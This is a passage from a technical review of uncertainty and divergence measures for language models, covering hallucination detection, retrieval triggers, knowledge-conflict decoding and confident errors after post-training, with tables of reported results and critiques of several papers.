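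Let h be the model's final hidden state with the ordinary prompt and h* the one with the ideal prompt. The network multiplies either state by the same matrix W to get the token scores, then applies the softmax. Replacing h with h* changes each score by at most ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖, where the double bars denote size. The logarithm of the softmax's total changes by no more than that, so each token's log-probability changes by at most twice this amount. Averaging over tokens gives

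KL(ideally prompted‖actual) ≤ 2 × ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

The distance ‖h* − h‖ is still unknown, so Bakman and colleagues divide it into gaps along directions in the hidden states that represent features. They study questions about a supplied text and choose three features by judgement: whether the model relies on the text, understands it, and is honest.

To find each direction, they run the model with two contrasting prompts and compare its hidden states:

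- For reliance on the text, the prompts are "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge".
- For comprehension, one prompt includes the correct answer and the other doesn't.
- For honesty, the prompts are "be honest" and "be a liar".

The feature is the main direction in which the hidden states differ. The researchers use 256 answers labelled as right or wrong to choose the best layer for each feature and to fit three weights. Scoring a new answer then takes three simple calculations on its hidden states and no further sampling.

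The table compares this method with semantic entropy from five samples and with SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states with the same number of labels. The scores are prediction rejection ratios, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Feature gaps | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qasper (scientific papers) | 0.649 | 0.427 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.476 | 0.530 |
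| Llama 3.1 8B, NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.597 | 0.519 | 0.473 |
| Mistral 7B, Qasper | 0.597 | 0.516 | 0.444 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.542 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Mistral 7B, NarrativeQA | 0.385 | 0.544 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qasper | 0.585 | 0.414 | 0.591 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.358 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, NarrativeQA | 0.510 | 0.475 | 0.451 |

Feature gaps beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine cases and SAPLMA in seven. They also held up better than SAPLMA when the training and test questions came from different datasets. The one case where they did not beat semantic entropy was Mistral on NarrativeQA. Bakman and colleagues point out that 13.3% of the inputs in that case were longer than Mistral can process, but semantic entropy worked reasonably well with the same model and stories.

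These results support using the score to detect errors, but they don't show that it measures the divergence. The researchers never compute the ideally prompted model's hidden state. They assume that its value for each feature is a fixed multiple of the actual model's, and choose the multiples to predict whether answers are correct. The final score is a trained classifier with three inputs. It isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, since the true gap may involve many other features.

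The ideal prompt is also a weaker reference when the answer has to come from the model's weights, because it is one fixed text for all questions and can't contain every fact the model lacks. If neither the weights nor the prompt contain an obscure person's birthday, the ideally prompted model has to guess too, so its divergence from the original model can be small. Bakman and colleagues tested the method only on questions that came with a relevant text, where a better prompt could help the model use information it already had.

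## Finding questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer

Before relying on a model's answer, a person or program has to decide whether the model has the necessary knowledge. If it doesn't, they can look the fact up, ask the user what the question means, or give no answer. When the correct answers are available, entropy and divergence can be used together to sort facts by how firmly and how correctly the model holds them. For new questions, the model's knowledge can only be estimated indirectly.

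### An audit of known facts

The audit works best on facts with a single correct answer. It has four steps:

1. Ask about each fact without giving the answer, group the model's answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of this distribution, P.
2. State the fact in the prompt and ask again, which gives a second distribution, Q. If the correct answer still has a probability below 0.5, the model is unresponsive to being told.
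3. Among the remaining facts, high entropy in P means that the model has no firm belief.
4. For the others, compute KL(Q‖P). A small divergence means that the model held the fact correctly, and a large one means that it had a firm wrong belief.

The table applies these steps to the capitals of four countries, using invented probabilities. Each distribution lists the correct answer first, then three wrong ones. The cut-offs are 0.8 nats for entropy and 0.5 for divergence.

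| Country | P (before) | Q (after) | Entropy of P | KL(Q‖P) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.401 | 0.006 | Held correctly |
| Palau | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.366 | 0.927 | No firm belief |
| Australia | 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.401 | 3.145 | Firm wrong belief |
| Turkey | 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.90, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.401 | 0.002 | Unresponsive |

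Entropy alone separates only Palau from the rest, because it is the same for France, Australia and Turkey, although the model is right about only one of those three. Divergence alone would not distinguish France from Turkey, because the model's answer hardly changes in either case.

Since the auditor has the correct answers, the first prompt is enough to show that the model knows the capital of France but not the other three capitals. The second prompt shows that supplying a document would help with Palau and Australia, while the question about Turkey needs a different wording or a different model. Entropy is still useful when the correct answer has a low probability, because it shows whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one wrong answer or spread over many. If the auditor can only sample answers, KL(Q‖P) could be infinite, so the auditor should use the Jensen–Shannon divergence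 instead.

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did a similar audit without computing entropy. They wrote three questions about each of 6,471 facts. They classed a model as right about a fact if it answered all three correctly, wrong if it missed all three, and uncertain otherwise. The four models were wrong about 11% to 20% of the facts. These probably include both facts a model held firm wrong beliefs about and facts it had no firm belief about. The entropy of the answers could separate the two.

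The researchers then put a passage containing the correct answer before 400 of the questions each model had got wrong. Three of the models gave exactly the right answer 87–91% of the time, but Llama 3 8B did so only 60% of the time. It may still have responded to the passage in some of the other 40% of cases. On facts it already knew, adding a correct passage lowered its exact-match score from 91% to 65%, probably because it wrote more than the answer. An audit should therefore grade the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording.

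### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

When the correct answer is unknown, one option is to ask the model whether it can answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without generating any text. The prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", and the method computes the probability of "Yes" from the network's hidden states. It does this at every layer and at several of the last tokens in the prompt, then averages the probabilities, giving the most weight to the last layer and token. The average, called Internal Confidence, requires no training but does require access to the hidden states.

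The AUROCs below show how well three scores predicted whether Qwen2.5-14B would answer correctly. The researchers adapted the token entropy score to work before the model answers.

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| "Yes" at the last layer and token | 0.678 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Token entropy | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.664 |

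Internal Confidence was clearly better than entropy on factual questions, but about the same on arithmetic. For the smallest model, Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters, averaging over layers and tokens was no better overall than using the plain probability of "Yes".

The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On the arithmetic problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while semantic entropy took 152 seconds and had a lower AUROC (0.600). The probability of the model's complete answer took 25 seconds and had a slightly higher AUROC (0.685) than Internal Confidence, though Chen and colleagues describe Internal Confidence, their own score, as the best. Internal Confidence is therefore a reasonable first filter, but an AUROC of about 0.7 is too low to rely on for any one question.

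An older method, KEEN, estimates how much a model knows about a person, place or thing from its name alone. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the text "This document describes" followed by the subject's name. They averaged the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They then trained a probe that uses a weighted sum of these averages to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and the test subjects did not appear in the training data.

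The KEEN probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the subject's Wikipedia page views. When the researchers trained LLaMA 2 further on articles about certain subjects, the scores for those subjects rose, so the probe responds to new knowledge. But it gives only one number per subject. Pythia 12B answered 67% of the questions about George Washington correctly, and even a perfect estimate of that percentage would not show which questions it would get wrong. KEEN is therefore better suited to finding subjects that need more training data than to deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

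### A missing fact or an unclear question

Looking something up doesn't help if the user's question is unclear. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) try to identify the cause of high entropy from a model's answers. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over then. The model has the relevant facts, but the question doesn't specify a date.

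Their method samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question for diagnosis if the entropy is above 0.89. The paper does not give the unit, but it must be bits, because one of the diagnosed examples is a five-to-five split, which has an entropy of 1 bit but only 0.693 nats. A seven-to-three split would fall just below the threshold. A second language model then reads the answers and attributes the disagreement to an unclear question, a knowledge gap, or both.

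To test these labels, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and measured the entropy again. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 37% for questions labelled unclear and by 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, it fell by 28% and 24%. Entropy fell more for the unclear questions, as expected, but the differences are too small for the labels to be reliable on individual questions.

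For knowledge gaps, the second model also identifies the missing fact or concept. The researchers searched the web for a passage about it, added the passage to the prompt and asked the question again. On difficult physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. The researchers didn't compare this with adding a passage on another topic from the same field, so it's unclear how much the diagnosis itself contributed. Of 40 physics and chemistry questions they examined by hand, the model still got 23 wrong with the passage, mostly through faulty logic or calculation, so high entropy on such questions isn't always due to a missing fact. The method also doesn't examine confident errors, because their entropy is below the threshold.

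### Deciding when to retrieve a document

Many systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. This can supply missing knowledge, but a search takes time and may return something irrelevant or false. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that a system should search only when retrieval would remove more uncertainty than it adds.

Most of the triggers use token probabilities, because sampling several answers is slower. FLARE (2023) drafts the next sentence and searches if any token's probability is below a threshold. DRAGIN (2024) combines token entropy with attention weights, which indicate how much each token influences later ones, and ignores common words such as "the". More recent methods are simpler. *L-RAG* (2026) averages the entropy over the first part of the answer. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) drafts a few tokens without documents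 and computes either their average entropy or a score based on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. At its simplest setting, this score is the second token's probability divided by the first's. For the capital of Australia, it is 0.05/0.90 ≈ 0.06 under the firm distribution and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 under the loose one.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the correct answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. IRCoT searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer, without measuring uncertainty.

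| Questions | Never search | Always search once | Mean token entropy | DRAGIN | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 (0.88) | 48.0 (2.24) | 47.8 (2.70) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 (0.95) | 29.8 (2.14) | 26.8 (2.68) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 (0.30) | 66.6 (2.06) | 60.8 (2.74) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.8 (0.93) | 45.6 (2.92) | 45.4 (4.38) |
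| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (0.99) | 43.0 (2.56) | 43.8 (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (1.00) | 13.4 (3.15) | 13.8 (4.08) |

With 500 questions, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Mean entropy saved many searches only on TriviaQA, where always searching made the model slightly less accurate. On the other datasets, mean entropy triggered a search for at least 88% of the questions, so the results were almost the same as with always searching.

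DRAGIN did better than mean entropy on the last three datasets, whose questions require several facts. But IRCoT did equally well on them, which suggests that the benefit came from searching repeatedly rather than from detecting missing knowledge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that DRAGIN was poor at predicting which questions the model could answer without help. Mean entropy is therefore the better choice for simple questions, especially as DRAGIN ran the model two to three times as often.

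A trigger based on entropy cannot detect when a model confidently makes something up. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a case where DRAGIN found high uncertainty at "II", a token copied from the question, and low uncertainty at the made-up name of a film director. Instead of entropy, *QuCo-RAG* uses counts from a large body of training text. It runs a search when a name in the question is rare in that text, or when two names that the model has linked never occur together there. This improved exact-match scores by up to 14 points on models including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, even though the counts came from the training text of a different model, OLMo 2.

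### Deciding how much weight the document gets

Once a system has a document, it can compare the model's next-token distribution without the document (P) and with it (Q), and adjust Q before choosing a token. CK-PLUG, which *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduced, uses the entropy change. If the entropy falls or stays the same, CK-PLUG leaves Q alone. If it rises, CK-PLUG treats this as a conflict and replaces the log-probabilities with

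(2α − 1) log P + (1 − α) log Q, where α = H(Q) / [H(P) + H(Q)]

It then applies the softmax. H(Q) is larger than H(P) in these cases, so α is above 0.5 and the adjustment always favours the model's own knowledge.

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) always favours the document. Its new distribution is proportional to Q × (Q/P)^w, where w is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q in bits.

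Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney and Melbourne 0.05 each, and is then shown a document with the false claim that the capital is Sydney. If the document changes the probabilities to 0.45 for Canberra, 0.45 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne, the entropy rises. CK-PLUG then raises Canberra to 0.67, while AdaCAD raises Sydney to 0.58. But if the document changes the probabilities to 0.90 for Sydney and 0.05 for each of the others, the entropy stays the same. CK-PLUG then makes no adjustment, and AdaCAD raises Sydney to 0.99. Both methods would make the same adjustments if the document were right and the model's original answer wrong.

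#### Comparisons of the methods

Each method improved results in its own paper. CK-PLUG raised the scores on most of the six retrieval tasks, usually by less than four points. AdaCAD scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary generation on average over several models and six sets of questions. Most of those questions came with a passage known to be relevant. Other researchers had built one of the sets, NQ-Swap, by replacing the answer in each passage with a false one. The false answer counts as correct, which rewards following the passage.

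Pham and Tran scored answers against the truth instead. In GRACE, their set of questions with supporting facts from a database, the supplied facts are equally often correct, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. In ClashEval, 89% of the documents contain altered information. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

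| Method | GRACE | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the document | 27.5 | −40.2 |
| CK-PLUG | 11.4 | −41.3 |
| AdaCAD | 15.0 | −50.4 |

Neither method beat the ordinary prompt on either test, and the two methods ranked in opposite order on the two tests. AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods on the part of GRACE where the supplied facts were correct, at 66.8 against 55.7 for the ordinary prompt. When the supplied facts were wrong, it turned many abstentions into wrong answers. Which method is better therefore depends largely on how often the supplied facts are correct.

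Jiang and colleagues compared AdaCAD with two methods that use entropy, *CoCoA* and COIECD. COIECD, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), compares each token's surprisal with the document to the entropy without it, and treats tokens with unusual differences as conflicts. The researchers' own method, ARR, favours the document if it raises the probability of the top token and the model's knowledge otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence sets the size of the adjustment. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers, averaged over the four base models:

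| Method | Document right, model wrong | Document wrong, model right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| *CoCoA* | 48.4 | 0.8 | 44.6 |
| ARR | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

The result for *CoCoA* applies to its public code, which adds a term favouring the document that is missing from the published formula.

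AdaCAD's disadvantage here may depend on details of the test. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, it scored 0.8 points above ordinary generation in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but 3.3 points below it in those by Jiang's group.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a fall in entropy showed whether to favour the document more accurately than a large Jensen–Shannon divergence did, which makes sense because the divergence has no direction. Entropy change is more useful for choosing between the document and the model's own knowledge, and divergence for deciding how far to adjust. But a confident answer can still be false, and ARR failed 78% of the time when the document was wrong and the model right. With the chat version of Llama 2 13B, it also did worse than ordinary generation.

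### Setting a threshold

All of these scores need a threshold, which depends on the cost of mistakes. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −c, and looking the fact up v on average, after subtracting the cost of the search. If the model is right with probability p, answering from its own knowledge is worth p − c(1 − p). This is more than v when

p > (v + c) / (1 + c)

Giving no answer has a value of zero. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the model should answer only when p is above 0.5, which is the rule Pham and Tran use. If looking the fact up has a value of 0.5, p has to be above 0.75.

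To convert a score into p, an experimenter needs questions that have known answers and resemble those the system will receive. Suppose the experimenter sorts 400 such questions by entropy into four equal groups. From the lowest-entropy group to the highest, the model answers 92%, 80%, 55% and 25% correctly. If the only alternative to answering is to give no answer, the threshold belongs between the third and fourth groups. If the system can look facts up, and a lookup has a value of 0.5, the threshold belongs between the second and third.

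With 100 questions in a group, a figure of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between thresholds could easily be due to chance. The experimenter should also measure how much looking facts up helps in each group, since searching can replace correct answers with wrong ones. A final check needs questions that were not used to choose the threshold.

A new model requires a new threshold because its probabilities may be more or less spread out for the same level of knowledge. Chat models in particular can have very low entropy even when they are wrong. Changing the prompt or sampling settings can also require a new threshold. For example, a threshold of 1.7 nats chosen with ten samples per question would never trigger a search with five, because the entropy of five samples can't exceed 1.61 nats.

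How closely scores match accuracy also varies by subject. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average gap between Internal Confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points on arithmetic but 27 on trivia. Pham and Tran trained a classifier on GRACE to estimate the probability that each candidate answer was right. Its average error on GRACE was about 5 percentage points with Llama, but on ClashEval it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

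If only the share of reliable documents changes, Pham and Tran show that a correction can replace new labels. It works with the log-odds of p, log[p/(1 − p)], and applies to answers taken from the document:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new share − log-odds of the old share

Suppose the classifier was trained on data in which 25% of the documents were right, and it gives such an answer a probability of 0.40. If 75% are right in the new setting, the corrected probability is 0.86, and the system should give the answer instead of abstaining. The correction is exact only if the original probabilities were calibrated and nothing else has changed, so a new subject still requires new labelled questions.

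## Predicting which answers are false

A detector can use the probabilities of the tokens in a model's answer, and it can sample more answers to the same question to see whether they differ. Both signals are most useful when the model gives a different false answer each time. They are least useful when it repeats the same false answer, because the entropy is then as low as when it repeats a correct one.

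### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines the two kinds of error by comparing the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token with fifteen more sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A false first answer is a self-consistent error if the other fifteen all have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any differ. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

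The second figure follows largely from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy computed from their counts is zero, and no correct answer can have a lower value. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5.

The AUROC over all errors is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. It would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. The share of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling settings. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives a false answer a probability of 0.90 and the only alternative 0.10, fifteen samples will all repeat the false answer 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, they will do so 83% of the time.

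Self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. In multiple-choice tests, some of the agreement between a model's answers reflects an option's position rather than its content. When the researchers shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Anyone who samples multiple-choice answers should therefore change the order of the options each time.

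### False answers to questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a false answer because it learned something false, or it may do so even though it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for the second kind of error in seven models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

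The researchers first selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly all six times it was asked. They then asked each question again after a short introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a test, and the text contains small spelling mistakes. They kept the cases where the model's answer was now false.

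Researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from false ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the false answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. Instruction tuning increased certainty in false answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's false answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had at least 0.9. Gemma 27B was as certain of its false answers as Gemma 9B, or slightly more so.

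The certain errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 28% of the questions that had a certain error under either introduction had one under both. Randomly chosen errors would have overlapped by 5%.

The second introduction describes Alice as the smarter student but has Bob answer, so a model that continues the text with a wrong answer may be imitating Bob. The child's request doesn't have this problem, and it also produced high-certainty errors. The 10–40% is a share only of the false answers to questions the model could answer correctly, because Simhi and colleagues left out questions where the model believed something false.

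Asking the question in several ways might expose these errors, since each model had answered the plain version correctly.

### What post-training does to entropy

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained assistant versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while each post-trained model made between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase.

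Part of that increase arises because tuned models give more confident answers of every kind, including correct ones. The error rate among confident answers separates the two effects:

| Model | Confident answers, base | False among them | Confident answers, tuned | False among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
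| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

By this measure, a confident answer from a tuned model is about 3 to 10 times as likely to be false.

Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the three stages of the public training recipe Tülu 3: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

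| Stage | Entropy of the first token (nats) | Questions answered confidently | False among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.63 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| Preference training | 2.15 | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 28.5% | 13.5% |

Entropy falls at every stage, and the error rate among confident answers rises. Huang and colleagues partly attribute this to the formula for preference training, which always rewards a larger gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, even if the model has no information about either.

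They attribute most of the extra errors to the changed weights rather than to the chat format of the prompt, but their counts only partly support this. Without the chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B, and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. So about half of the increase over the base model remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama.

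The paper's figures also conflict. Tuned Mistral has 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another. Tuning lowers its accuracy in the first table but raises it in a third. The direction of the effect matches what Simhi and colleagues found, so it is more trustworthy than its exact size.

#### Detecting errors among confident answers

Many of the confident errors survived resampling. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of Mistral's and 72% of Qwen's persisted across ten new samples. At a temperature of 1, 44% and 50% did. Huang and colleagues then tested how well several scores separated 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers. The AUROCs included:

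| Score | Mistral 7B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (agreement of ten samples) | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Final-layer entropy is the ordinary entropy of the next token. It still carries a signal because a confident answer can leave up to about 5% of the probability for other tokens, and ten samples often include none of those tokens. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.999 and another 0.96. Ten samples all agree 99% of the time for the first and 66% of the time for the second, so self-consistency will usually give both answers the same score, even though their token probabilities differ.

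Entropy also reflects how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the other 0.04 belongs to a single token, the entropy is 0.168. If 40 tokens share it equally, the entropy is 0.316. This extra information seems to add little in practice, since entropy beat the plain probability by only 0.025 and 0.009. With 1,000 answers per model, differences that small could be chance.

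The self-consistency result needs some caution because the same table's figures for Mistral contradict each other. The table lists a false-alarm rate of 8% at the point where the score detects 95% of the errors. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.87, but the reported AUROC is lower. The lower AUROC fits better with how often the errors persisted.

Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. Other studies found clearly better results for tuned models on trivia, so the 0.51 probably applies only to the confident answers.

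### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Stable errors can also develop within one long answer. If a model wrongly writes that an obscure scientist grew up in Vienna, it may then confidently add that the scientist studied at the University of Vienna. The second claim is likely given the first, so its entropy can be low.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested this by checking claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) against the web. The test compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims directly after it. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many (10,900 against 2,858).

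Chakrabarti also compared each model's next-token distribution, p, with that of a stronger model, r. For every possible token, let δ = log p − log r. The average of δ under p is KL(p‖r), and

average of δ² = KL(p‖r)² + variance of δ

The variance measures how unevenly the two models disagree across tokens. Suppose p gives Sydney 0.90 and Canberra and Melbourne 0.05 each, while r gives Canberra 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. The KL divergence is then 2.457 and the variance is 1.90, and computing either one requires both p and r.

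At the first unsupported claim, the entropy, the KL divergence and the variance rose together. The entropy then halved within one token, while the KL divergence and the square root of the variance took three to five tokens to halve. A classifier that used δ to identify unsupported tokens had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71.

Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based only on a model's own distribution can't detect these later errors, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. Such a detector can't compute the disagreement with another model, but its score may still correlate with that disagreement. The entropy comparison also includes only unsupported claims. If supported claims late in an answer have lower entropy too, the detector could separate true claims from false ones as well as it does earlier in the answer. The stronger model, which was Qwen3 14B in most of these comparisons, is also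 an imperfect reference, since the web checks supported only 69% of its claims on the same test.

### Using the whole pattern of token entropies

Averaging the entropy over an answer's tokens can hide one very uncertain token among many easy ones. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average with the maximum. They first collect the token entropies from many correct answers. For any value z, let F(z) be the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most z. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of a new answer is then

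CES = √[F(average entropy) × F(maximum entropy)]

Suppose F(0.5) is 0.80 and F(1.6) is 0.98. An answer whose four tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 has an average entropy of 0.5 and a CES of 0.885. An answer with an entropy of 0.5 at every token has the same average but a CES of 0.80.

Villani and colleagues ran 80 experiments, one for each combination of ten models and eight datasets, with 500 answers in each. In all 80, the distribution of token entropies had a different shape in false answers than in correct ones, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages. These differences were statistically significant, but the tests treat the tokens of one answer as independent, which probably makes the results look too certain.

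The practical gain was small. The paper gives detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, which make 16 comparisons. CES beat the plain average entropy in 10 of them, by between −0.013 and 0.021, for a mean gain of about 0.005 in AUROC. Some of the results were:

| Model and questions | CES | Average token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.703 |
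| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.525 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4o mini, SQuAD | 0.744 | 0.748 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.536 |

CES scored higher than semantic entropy on all eight datasets for GPT-4o mini and on five of eight for Llama, although it needs only one answer. Semantic entropy had beaten a token-based score by about 0.1 in a 2024 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The newer results suggest that this advantage does not hold for every model and dataset.

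Villani and colleagues built F from the same answers they tested, which could inflate the scores. The effect is probably small, because a version that builds F from all answers, without labels, did almost exactly as well. A more serious concern is that they compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies and kept the one with the best average rank.

Villani and colleagues prove that detection becomes nearly certain as answers get longer, if false answers have higher average and maximum entropies than true ones. The proof does not help detect confident errors. They acknowledge that no test of this kind can separate true and false answers with the same entropy distribution. They also warn that the score is weaker for answers shorter than ten tokens, which include most names and dates.

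### Layer divergence and entropy in document-based answers

When a system supplies a document, a false answer may come from the model's own knowledge overriding the text. ReDeEP, an earlier detector, looks for this inside the network with two scores:

- The knowledge score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two next-token distributions, one read from the hidden state before a feed-forward layer and one after it. A large divergence suggests that the layer, which researchers regard as a store of knowledge, changed the prediction.
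- The context score is the similarity between the current hidden state and those of the document's tokens that receive the most attention.

The detector multiplies each score by a weight and subtracts the second from the first.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces both scores. The new knowledge score is the absolute difference between the semantic entropy before and after the layer. The new context score measures how far the current token's semantic entropy is from that of the document's tokens. Both scores take semantic entropy from a probe like those of Kossen and colleagues. Wang therefore compares two ways of measuring change inside a network, not the entropy of a model's answers with a divergence between answers.

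Wang reports two sets of AUROCs. In the first, only the knowledge score changes. The second compares the complete methods.

| Model and dataset | Original scores | Knowledge score replaced | ReDeEP | SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, RAGTruth | 0.727 | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3, HalluRAG | 0.716 | 0.744 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B, RAGTruth | 0.653 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| Mistral 7B, HalluRAG | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
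| Qwen 2.5 7B, RAGTruth | 0.752 | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HalluRAG | 0.663 | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.712 |

Replacing the divergence alone raised the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.081. But the "original scores" and "ReDeEP" columns should describe the same method, and the paper does not explain why the ReDeEP values are higher in every row. Compared with those higher values, the complete new method changed the AUROC by between −0.001 and 0.025. In three rows, replacing both scores did worse than replacing only one. Wang claims accuracy gains of 3–10%, but the gains over ReDeEP were at most 2.8 percentage points. The results are weak evidence that entropy is better than divergence for this task.

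### Consistency or truth?

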